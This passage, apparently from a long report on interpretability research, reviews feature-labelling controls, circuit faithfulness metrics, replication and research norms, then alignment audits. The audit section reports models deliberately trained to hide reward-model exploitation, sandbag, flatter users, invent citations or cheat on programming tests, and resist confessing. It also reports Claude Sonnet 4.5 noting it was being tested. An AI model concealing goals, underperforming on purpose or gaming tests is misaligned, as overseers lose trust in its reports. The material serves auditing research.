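| Only the part that can't affect the output | 0% |

Most of the effect disappeared when the team removed a part of the direction that can't affect the output. If the direction had really carried the information, this should have made little difference. For comparison, the team also searched the main activation that passes from layer to layer. The direction found there reduced the preference by 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it. A 140.7% reduction means the model usually favoured the wrong name. The method can therefore find a genuine representation, and researchers can use the removal test to check whether it has.

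According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, researchers who defended the search algorithm replied that the explanation still lets people predict and control the model. That is a good answer for people who only want to steer a model, but it doesn't help much if they want to monitor its reasoning, because they would be watching a direction the model doesn't normally use.

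Even a genuine circuit may be one of many that produce the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, they could read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, such as AND and OR, in 536 different ways. That makes 45,543 explanations of one simple behaviour, most of them incompatible with one another.

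Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which are much larger but also use the same parts for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. A researcher who stops at the first circuit that works has run only a positive test, without checking whether other circuits work as well.

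*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an even simpler case that suggests a remedy. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the network answers yes if either is on. A circuit containing only A reproduces every answer, and so does one containing only B. But if a researcher turns A on while the input is no, the network answers yes while the circuit with only B predicts no, so that circuit is ruled out. Turning B on instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both neurons. In a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

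### How often researchers make these mistakes

These experiments show that each kind of error is possible, and sometimes alarmingly easy to make, but not how many published findings contain one. Estimating that would require retesting a sample of published labels and circuits.

Measuring confirmation bias would require researchers who already favour an explanation and a record of how they treat evidence against it. None of the experiments described above kept such a record, but the BERT study came close to measuring a related weakness. Its readers sometimes saw ten randomly chosen sentences and didn't know which sets were random. The percentages below for one reader are averages calculated from the published counts.

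| Source of the ten sentences | One reader alone saw a pattern | Both readers saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 sets) | 84% | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 91% | 82% |
| Drawn at random (29 sets) | 33% | 14% |

A reader working alone saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. Some of these patterns may have been real, because a collection of Wikipedia passages will contain several about wars or football. But one reader reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed some of this difference to imagination.

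The readers were members of the research team, so the figures do describe interpretability researchers. But there were only six of them, and they weren't attached to any hypothesis. Someone who has spent a month on a feature might be easier to convince, or might know it well enough to be harder to fool.

### What the checks cost

The quickest check is to read examples from the feature's whole activation range. In the invented Paris example, only about two of 20 passages drawn at random from all the active ones would fit the label. The researcher should also write ten new passages that fit the label and see whether the feature responds, since this can reveal a label that is too broad. Together, these checks take less than an hour. But weak activations are harder to interpret, and researchers may be tempted to dismiss them without testing whether they affect the model's answers.

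Researchers sometimes adopt only half of this check. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the BERT illusion by drawing examples from a varied collection of texts and by studying neurons that predict one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. That is a reasonable defence against relying on a single narrow collection. But the study leaves the neurons' behaviour below their maximum range to future work, and the label in the Paris example failed in that lower range.

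Comparing a method with a simple baseline takes a little more work. If a search for the word "Paris" detects the same passages as the feature, the feature adds little as a detector. In the GPT-2 experiment, patching the whole layer served as a simple baseline, and it had no effect, which was an early sign that something was wrong. DeepMind's team changed direction largely because ordinary probes beat its SAEs. The main deterrent to running a baseline may be that it could beat the researcher's own method. Researchers also have little incentive to spend as long improving a baseline as they spent on their own method, so it helps if someone else builds it.

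Random-model controls vary widely in how much computing they need. For a probe, shuffling the labels or randomising one block of the network takes little computing, and 20 random versions are enough for the usual 5% threshold. For an SAE, researchers have to train a new one for each random version. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor per SAE, for language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, so 20 versions would take ten days. Researchers also have to decide what to randomise. They can keep the model's initial representation of each word to test what the layers add, or randomise everything to test whether training matters at all.

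Writing down a prediction takes about a minute, but the prediction has to be one that could fail. Suppose a researcher has labelled a feature "tourist sights". Predicting that it will respond to a passage about the Louvre is a weak test, because the Louvre already fits the label. It is more useful to predict that the feature won't respond to a railway station in Lyon, since a response would suggest that the label is too narrow. Having the prediction in writing also prevents the researcher from deciding afterwards that a station is a sort of sight. Lindsey and colleagues got some of this protection by naming their features before measuring the effects.

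Psychologists responded to a run of false findings partly by registering their analyses in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that interpretability researchers could do the same, but it doesn't test the idea. It also exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, which seems right, since a researcher still looking for a hypothesis has nothing to register. The danger is that a researcher will explore for three weeks and then present the result as if it came from a test.

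A colleague can help by trying to refute the explanation. In the BERT study, requiring two readers to agree cut the share of random sets with a reported pattern from 33% to 14%, while the share for neurons fell only from 84% to 80%. It also doubled the reading time. Those readers weren't trying to refute each other, and a reader who was would probably catch more mistakes. In Dunbar's laboratories, people outside a project were the ones who suggested other causes. But colleagues who use the same tools may share the same assumptions, and two readers also agreed on a pattern for most of the random directions.

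In a blind test, researchers don't know which answer they would welcome. The BERT team used a simple interface that mixed real and random sets, which any group could build in an afternoon. A test in which one team hides a behaviour in a model for another to find takes far more work. Blinding protects only against the reader's expectations. The BERT readers didn't know which sentences came from random directions, but they still saw patterns there because the sentences really were alike. The team found the problem only by using random directions as a control.

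### AI systems that label features

Language models now write many feature labels, and the usual procedure includes positive testing. In the study by Korznikov and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated a feature, then wrote a description. A person or a model labelling features this way would be prone to choose a label that is too narrow.

The next step corrects some of this. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 new passages, and had to identify which ones activated the feature. Fifty did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were random passages that didn't. If the 50 active passages in the Paris example came at random from all 10,000, "sights in Paris" would fit about six of them. The copy would then get roughly 56 of the 100 right, hardly better than guessing, and the label would fail.

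A label that is too broad could still pass the test. Suppose "anything French" fits 45 of the 50 active passages. Random passages seldom mention France, so the copy would correctly reject nearly all of the other 50, and the label would score about 95% even if the feature didn't activate on most French topics. To catch this, the test would have to include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

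The evidence from research agents is mixed on whether models themselves tend to favour their first idea. The agent that Haklay and colleagues studied planned sensible controls, while Goodfire's agents described poor scores as meaningful, but neither observation measures confirmation bias. Researchers could easily adapt the BERT design to test models. They could give a labelling model thousands of sets of passages, some of them random, allow it to answer "no pattern", and compare its error rate with the human readers' 33%. They could also test whether a second copy of the model catches the first one's errors as often as a second person does. If both copies see the same false patterns, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is correct.

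## How a finding comes to be judged convincing

A researcher who has run these checks still has to persuade other people. No one has systematically observed how interpretability researchers do this, so the evidence consists of the tests in their papers, their public comments on one another's work, and their own accounts of the field.

### Correlation, intervention and the indirect-object circuit

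The most widely accepted rule is that an intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses both to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

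The team began with an intervention, replacing each attention head's direct contribution to the answer with the contribution the same head made on a sentence about three other people. This identified three heads in the late layers that did most to support the right name. The team then found that these heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.59 out of 1, and that the more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's score.

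This suggests that the heads copy names, but a correlation on one kind of sentence could have other causes, so the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For these heads, that name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The team worked backwards from these "name movers" to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect the name that appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

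### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit like this, and the tests became a common standard. All three use F, the average amount by which the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's. F is 3.56 for the whole model. To measure F for the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. In the table, K is a set of heads that the team also removed, and only the size of each difference matters, not its sign.

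| Test | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the circuit alone do as well as the model? | F(model) − F(circuit) | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the lead |
| Completeness | Do the two still match after losing the same heads? | F(model without K) − F(circuit without K), which should be small for every K | Small for most sets tried, but up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Does each head matter? | F(circuit without K) − F(circuit without K and the head), which should be large for some K | At least 1% of the model's lead for every head |

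The team saw the need for the second test when they disabled all the name movers at once and the lead, surprisingly, fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This probably also explains why Bayat Makou and colleagues could remove the three strongest heads with almost no effect. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to their circuit, but faithfulness alone would have given them no reason to, since a simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the full circuit did.

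A completeness test should reveal when a circuit lacks the backup heads, because removing the name movers would then badly damage the circuit's performance but not the model's. The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so the team tested only a sample: ten random sets, each class of heads as a whole, and ten sets found by searching for the largest difference between the circuit and the model. The full circuit did well on the first two kinds, and the simpler one did worse. Both did about equally badly on the sets from the search, so the hardest test didn't show that the full circuit was better than the simpler one.

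Minimality is an easier test to pass, because the researcher needs to find only one set K for which a head matters, and the threshold for mattering is low, at 1% of the lead.

The team also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should lead it to make errors. The team tested this by adding a sentence about Mary between the one that introduces both people and the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 then favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. This is good evidence because the prediction could easily have failed, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit. They also list checks they skipped for lack of time, and they left the layers between the attention heads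 largely unexplained.

### How the score depends on the measurement

The 87% also depends on how the team removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven influential studies and found that no two used the same procedure. Some removed whole components and others removed single connections. They also differed in what they replaced the removed values with and at which tokens.

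When Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit with other reasonable procedures, they got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means the circuit favours the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The procedure closest to the original claim, which removes single connections at specified tokens, gave a median well over 100%.

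Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, and the other order gives their circuit a much higher score. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

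The scores differ because the procedures test different things. Replacing a value with zero removes all the information in it, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences keeps that signal and tests only how the model chooses between the names.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny model to show that the correct circuit can depend on whether researchers test a connection by swapping in its value from another prompt or by setting it to zero. One connection in the model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the model, which makes it seem essential. This accounts for the poor results that Conmy and colleagues got on two tiny models, because they used values from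 other prompts but compared their results with the circuits that are correct for zeros. When compared with the circuits that are correct for swapped values, their program and two others recovered both circuits perfectly.

A more recent result casts doubt on whether researchers can use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited published circuits to create alternatives of equal size. They scored each one for faithfulness, then counted how often it gave the same answer as the whole model on new prompts. On the indirect-object task, the circuit that did worse on new prompts had the higher faithfulness score in 6.1% of pairs when the team replaced activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and in 24.7% when it used averages. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the figure was between 13.2%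 and 24.4%.

Geng and colleagues think this happens because removing most of a model gives the circuit unfamiliar inputs, and the score partly reflects how well the circuit happens to handle them. They selected 100 persistent wrong rankings, and restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of them. However, their test on new prompts also replaces most of the model, so it doesn't directly show how the intact model behaves.

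The damage looks small for a circuit that people have worked out by hand. When Geng and colleagues compared the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, using values from other prompts, the worse one scored higher 4.4% of the time. The average loss was a third of a percentage point, or one answer in 300. The risk is greater when a program tries thousands of circuits and keeps the one with the highest score.

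By 2026, researchers had responded mainly by adding tests. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways, including checking whether the discovery method finds the same circuit in fresh samples of data. *MechRL* (2026) removes the circuit from the model to see whether the behaviour collapses, and compares the circuit with a random one of the same size. It also checks for components that human researchers had already found, which is useful only if those researchers were right. But according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies still use a lenient evaluation that keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen parts, including connections the researchers never identified. This can make a circuit look better than it is.

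### Papers, updates and forum posts

Colleagues also judge a finding by where and how it appears. Anthropic publishes its main interpretability papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site grew out of a series that some of the same researchers began at OpenAI in 2020. Olah explained in a forum comment that the company considers no research area automatically safe to publish, and that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

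The site also carries short updates, which Anthropic has asked people since at least April 2024 to read like remarks at a lab meeting. This gives researchers room to report mixed results, as Der and colleagues did in June 2026 with an SAE that describes a whole message instead of each token. A judge model preferred its features for describing a message 77% of the time, but could use them to pick the right message from ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features. Anthropic's request only helps readers who remember it. If a later paper cites the 77% without the other results, it presents the claim as more settled without any new experiment, as Latour and Woolgar described.

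Anthropic sought outside opinions on its July 2026 paper about the Jacobian lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. "Global workspace" refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many of its systems at once. The external commentary on the paper includes contributions from the cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed that theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They are unusually well qualified to judge the comparison, but they also have an interest in seeing their theory succeed in a new field.

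Anthropic also asked a researcher to write a public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The reviewer concluded that the method was clearly finding something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace, but warned that it is easy to read too much into an analysis made after the results are in. Anthropic chose the reviewers, but anyone can read and respond to their reviews.

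Other responses were uninvited. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, another LessWrong post, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the lens's results on an older model. The method may not work on GPT-2, or the attempt may have had a bug, and the failure alone can't show which, as in the experimenter's regress. A third post proposed the R-lens, which is calculated differently to improve the lens's readings of early layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had built that change into their own version, which did better than both earlier lenses in their tests.

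Conference review adds judges the researchers did not choose, but it is under strain. Jang notes in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received over 21,000 submissions in 2025, up from roughly 3,300 in 2017. In a 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and one rejected more than half of the papers the other recommended for spotlight presentations. The experiment shows that reviewers disagree about which papers are outstanding. It does not show that they miss errors, but they seldom rerun experiments, so they would probably miss a bug in the code.

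### Replicating circuit tracing

Replication is a stronger test than review because somebody has to make the method work again. The largest example in interpretability is a joint post on circuit tracing by researchers at five organisations. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the post on August 6, 2025. EleutherAI, Goodfire and participants in Anthropic's Fellows program had each written their own software for making attribution graphs.

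According to the post on Neuronpedia, these groups reproduced many of the original findings. In a graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the prompt about the state containing Dallas activated features for Texas and then features for saying *Austin*. A second route led directly from Dallas to *Austin*. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because outsiders can't examine Claude's internals, the groups confirmed that the method gives similar results on another model but didn't check the finding about Claude itself. The replication also wasn't fully independent, since the post's first two authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had led the original papers.

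Disagreements between methods are at least as informative as agreements. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to a behaviour that others had already explained, GPT-2's completion of sentences about wars that last from one year to another. For a war that began in 1711, the graph showed a mix of rules of thumb. One feature responded only to years ending in a number close to 11 and favoured larger numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These rules differ somewhat from the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found. Part of the difference probably comes from how the replacement features are trained, which encourages narrow ones.

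Findings about addition conflicted in a similar way. Other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, while the graphs showed something more like a lookup table. The joint post attributes this difference to the method, which can break up geometric structures in the model. It also says that in many cases the error nodes, which nobody can interpret, prevent researchers from tracing the important paths. The original papers indicated that such limits were possible, but researchers learned where they matter only by trying to repeat the work on known mechanisms.

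### Two communities with different standards

How much evidence a finding needs also depends on who is judging it. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe two communities that study the internals of language models. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing on the subject since about 2016 and founded a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image models from saliency maps. When his group and others turned to language models in 2021, they attracted many newcomers who worried that AI might threaten humanity's survival and knew little of the earlier research.

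Until mid-2023, the newer community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed formal publication because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities. When the newer community began submitting papers to conferences, researchers from the older one complained that it was rediscovering known methods. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticised one paper for ignoring about five years of closely related work, including better baselines.

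Researchers' backgrounds may affect what evidence they find convincing. Early probing studies ran into serious trouble when probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers who remember this will want to see a random control before they trust a probe's results. Someone who entered the field through circuits may be more impressed by an intervention that changes the model's answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the newer circuits community validates its claims about attention heads causally more often, although the older interpretability community also used interventions.

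The newer community defined good work partly by taste. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic but left out the paper he credited with inventing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that people use "mechanistic" to mean research on causal mechanisms, research on any internals, research by members of the newer community, or all interpretability research.

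Their history documents the two communities' separate reading lists and venues better than it documents how strictly each judges a result. It relies largely on public posts, and Saphra's early papers belong to the older tradition. The division has also narrowed. Wang and colleagues' paper appeared at a major conference, researchers from both communities speak at the same workshops, and many language researchers now call their work mechanistic.

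### Proposals for firmer norms

Navaie proposes a common code of eight principles for all AI safety research. Researchers would register hypotheses in advance, release code and data, and report negative results. For any major safety claim, they would commission at least one independent team to try to break it, and they would publish criticism alongside the paper. A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle, choosing the lower score when in doubt. In a trial on eight papers, raters agreed fairly well, and the papers scored close to zero on keeping a structured record of what remains uncertain.

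Under these rules, Wang and colleagues would do well for reporting the test their circuit failed and releasing their code. They would do less well on independent challenge, which came from Miller and colleagues about twenty months later. The rules also deal with secrecy more openly than Anthropic's case-by-case review does. Researchers could withhold dangerous material, but they would have to list what they withheld and explain why, how others could get access, and when they would reconsider.

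The main objection is the time required. A hostile replication may take as long as the original project, and a laboratory that adopts the code when its rivals do not will publish more slowly than they do. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem that institutions must solve together, and would demand more of more important claims. The full set of duties would be excessive for a short illustration of one feature but seems reasonable for a claim that a model has no hidden goals.

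Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, address a different problem, which is how to choose between explanations that both fit the evidence. They cite two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for the same model that can't both be right. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list the virtues of a good explanation. It must describe a causal mechanism and make predictions that could fail. Beyond that, they give the most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. They define the last by the quantity

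hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes complexity. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "sights in Paris" and then adds "and railway stations in Lyon" to cover an exception. The longer label fits the data better but is more complex. If "French place names" covers the same cases more briefly, the first label was not hard to vary.

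By these standards, circuit explanations do well on accuracy and causal mechanism but poorly on connecting different behaviours. Researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom check whether the same components affect other tasks. The indirect-object circuit is a partial exception, because it contains induction heads, which other researchers had already found continuing repeated patterns. SAEs have a different weakness, which is that a researcher can always add features by training a larger one. Some of those features have little effect on the model's output, so they work like spare parameters that can fit data the explanation would otherwise miss.

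The most rigorous method Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss is the compact proof, which turns an explanation into a guarantee about the model's performance. For example, a model might report which of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 is larger. Running it on all 10,000 pairs proves how accurate it is but requires no understanding. If a researcher can prove from the weights that its answer depends only on the difference between the numbers, 199 cases are enough. If the explanation is only roughly true, the proof has to allow for the error, and the guarantee becomes weaker. A good explanation, whoever proposed it, therefore gives a short proof of a strong guarantee. In 2025, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

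The list of virtues applies more widely but is less decisive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that simplicity has several definitions, which can rank the same explanations differently. Even in the tiny network that Méloux and colleagues examined, choosing the simplest circuit left more than one candidate.

### Speed, reputation and good pictures

The best argument for informal sharing is that it lets people correct one another quickly. An improved version of the Jacobian lens appeared about three months after the original was published, following a public review and a failed replication. DeepMind's team could publish its negative results on SAEs without having to persuade a committee that the results were exciting enough. Forum readers can also object publicly, as Hendrycks and Ngo did to the team's change of direction.

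But researchers have to notice a result before they can correct it, and they don't pay equal attention to everyone. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole newer community. After the company reported promising results with SAEs in 2023, at least eleven follow-up papers and posts appeared in 2024, many of them improving the method, before DeepMind reported its disappointment with SAEs. The follow-ups may have been a sensible response to a promising idea, but a similar result from an unknown student would hardly have prompted as many.

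A striking picture can have a similar influence. Jang summarises an argument by Lee Sharkey that interpretability inherited its idea of a contribution from neuroscience, where showing that a neuron represents something interesting counts as progress. Neuroscientists found a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers found one for Donald Trump. People remember such examples longer than they remember how many other neurons the researchers looked at. If Cammarata is right about the car feature, forum readers and conference reviewers missed the mistake for years.

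The history of the indirect-object circuit suggests that access to the model and code matters more than speed. The most important correction to the finding went through conference review and took well over a year. It was possible only because GPT-2 is public and Wang and colleagues had released their code, so Miller and colleagues could change one step at a time and see how the score changed. Researchers could likewise test and improve the Jacobian lens on open models. To judge a claim about Claude's internals, outsiders have only the published figures and their opinion of the researchers who produced them. Informal publication probably does favor researchers with strong reputations in that situation, and so would a journal unless its referees could run the model.

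These are a few well-known cases, and nobody has counted the errors that went uncorrected. Such a count would be possible if each paper had a public record of attempts to replicate it, including the failed ones. Some of the software for this is in development, as Neuronpedia's community projects include a beta tool for replicating interpretability papers.

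## Using the tools in safety audits and incident investigations

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has unwanted goals or behaviours. Unlike researchers who choose their own projects, auditors work to a timetable set by a release date or a public incident, and they can't swap the question for one that suits their tools. They also seldom find out whether they were right, except in practice audits, where someone plants a problem in a model and others try to find it.

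### Practice audits with human teams

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an "auditing game", for which the company had trained a language model to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Developers often train language models with the help of a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to score answers. If a reward model gave extra credit to any answer with a bulleted list, for example, a language model could score higher by adding lists that nobody wanted. Anthropic explained how it trained the model for the game when it later released a similar one for outsiders to practise on.

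Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, so they had no reason to favour a particular answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

The auditors could also find the answer by other means, so that isn't a success rate for interpretability. DeepMind's interpretability team thought highly of the game and counts a hidden goal among the things SAEs have helped researchers discover. But it pointed out that the auditors had a dataset containing a small share of obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search of the data by meaning, and the team doubted that this would work on a real case.

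Searching the data is a good method for a company auditing its own model, since the company has the data. However, if a goal emerged by accident, there might be no such documents to find. To measure how much the model's internals and the data each helped, the organisers would have to give some teams only the internals and others only the data, and four teams would be too few for that comparison. The same people cannot repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

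The game also produced techniques that need no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the auditor drops the conversation format and has the model continue raw text. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

Auditors did worse in a second game, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A red team prepared models, some of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, and a blue team had to work out which ones. Prompts designed to make a model admit to sandbagging didn't reliably separate the sandbagging models from the others.

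Probes were more promising at first. The blue team used some trained on true and false statements and others trained on transcripts of models instructed to sandbag. Later, the red team gave models distracting behaviours that set off false alarms, and the blue team lost confidence in its probes. At one point the blue team was more than 90% sure that each of three models was sandbagging when none of them were. It put the chance at only 25% for a model that was sandbagging, and recommended that model as the only one fit for deployment.

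This was a harsh test, because an ordinary model doesn't have a red team working to confuse its auditors. But odd, harmless behaviour is common in real models too, and auditors who rely on a probe need to know how often it reacts to such behaviour.

### An AI investigator and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

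Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with as many ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The team also trained every version not to confess. They used a milder method for half of them and a stronger one that explicitly penalised confessions for the rest.

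The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Prefilling, one of the tools in the table, means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, such as "My secret instruction is". A helper is a second AI model that writes many varied inputs for a technique, runs them and returns the results.

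| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, raw text or writing as the user, with no helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Writing as the user, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

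The three best tools didn't use the model's internals, and two of them are based on the tricks in Anthropic's game. The tools that did were SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How useful these five tools were depended on how the team had trained the target model. The next table shows the average for the five.

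| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| From conversations | 34.4%, compared with 33.5% | 3.8 points worse |

Honesty steering made results worse throughout, which lowered the averages, but activation oracles and the other kind of steering each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens added little for any type of model. Even where the internal tools helped most, the best tools that didn't need access to a model's internals did better. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then trained strongly against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

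SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On an easier version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting. With SAEs it succeeded in eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. DeepMind's team recommends using SAEs this way, to suggest ideas the investigator didn't already have. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two tools that had helpers.

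### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed something useful when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. A helper fixes this by generating the inputs itself.

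A tool could also distract the agent from a better approach. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation.

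In other runs the agent had the right evidence but couldn't turn it into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was very close to the actual behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Agents also misinterpreted evidence that didn't come from a model's internals. They read Petri's accurate descriptions of a model that grew more and more enthusiastic and concluded that it was sycophantic.

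It is uncertain how much of this applies to people. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. An experienced researcher who saw the programming feature might well have thought of test cases. But Kaur and colleagues observed a data scientist explain away the spike at age 38, so people have a gap too.

Two features of the benchmark made the agent's task easier than a real audit. The agent needed only one correct guess in ten, whereas a real auditor has to decide which suspicion justifies delaying a release. The behaviours also came from narrow additional training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. Such changes should favour tools that read the internals, so those tools' modest results are more discouraging than they look. However, Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter raw SAE and oracle outputs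 in several stages because they were too long and noisy for an agent, so better filters might change the ranking.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In 2025, Anthropic used internal tools in a real audit before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model, describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them, while Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none.

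Sonnet 4.5's score of zero is hard to interpret because in over 80% of the scenarios the model also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It might have behaved well because it was well trained or because it thought someone was watching. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, also couldn't rule out that test awareness accounted for some of the model's low rates of deception.

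The interpretability team first looked for what had changed during training. It trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model and compared how active the SAE's features were in an early version of the model and the final one. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those whose activity increased most on the tempting scenarios, while there was little change on ordinary documents.

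A second method compared the outputs of an older model and the new one, by exaggerating the difference between the scores they gave each candidate word:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

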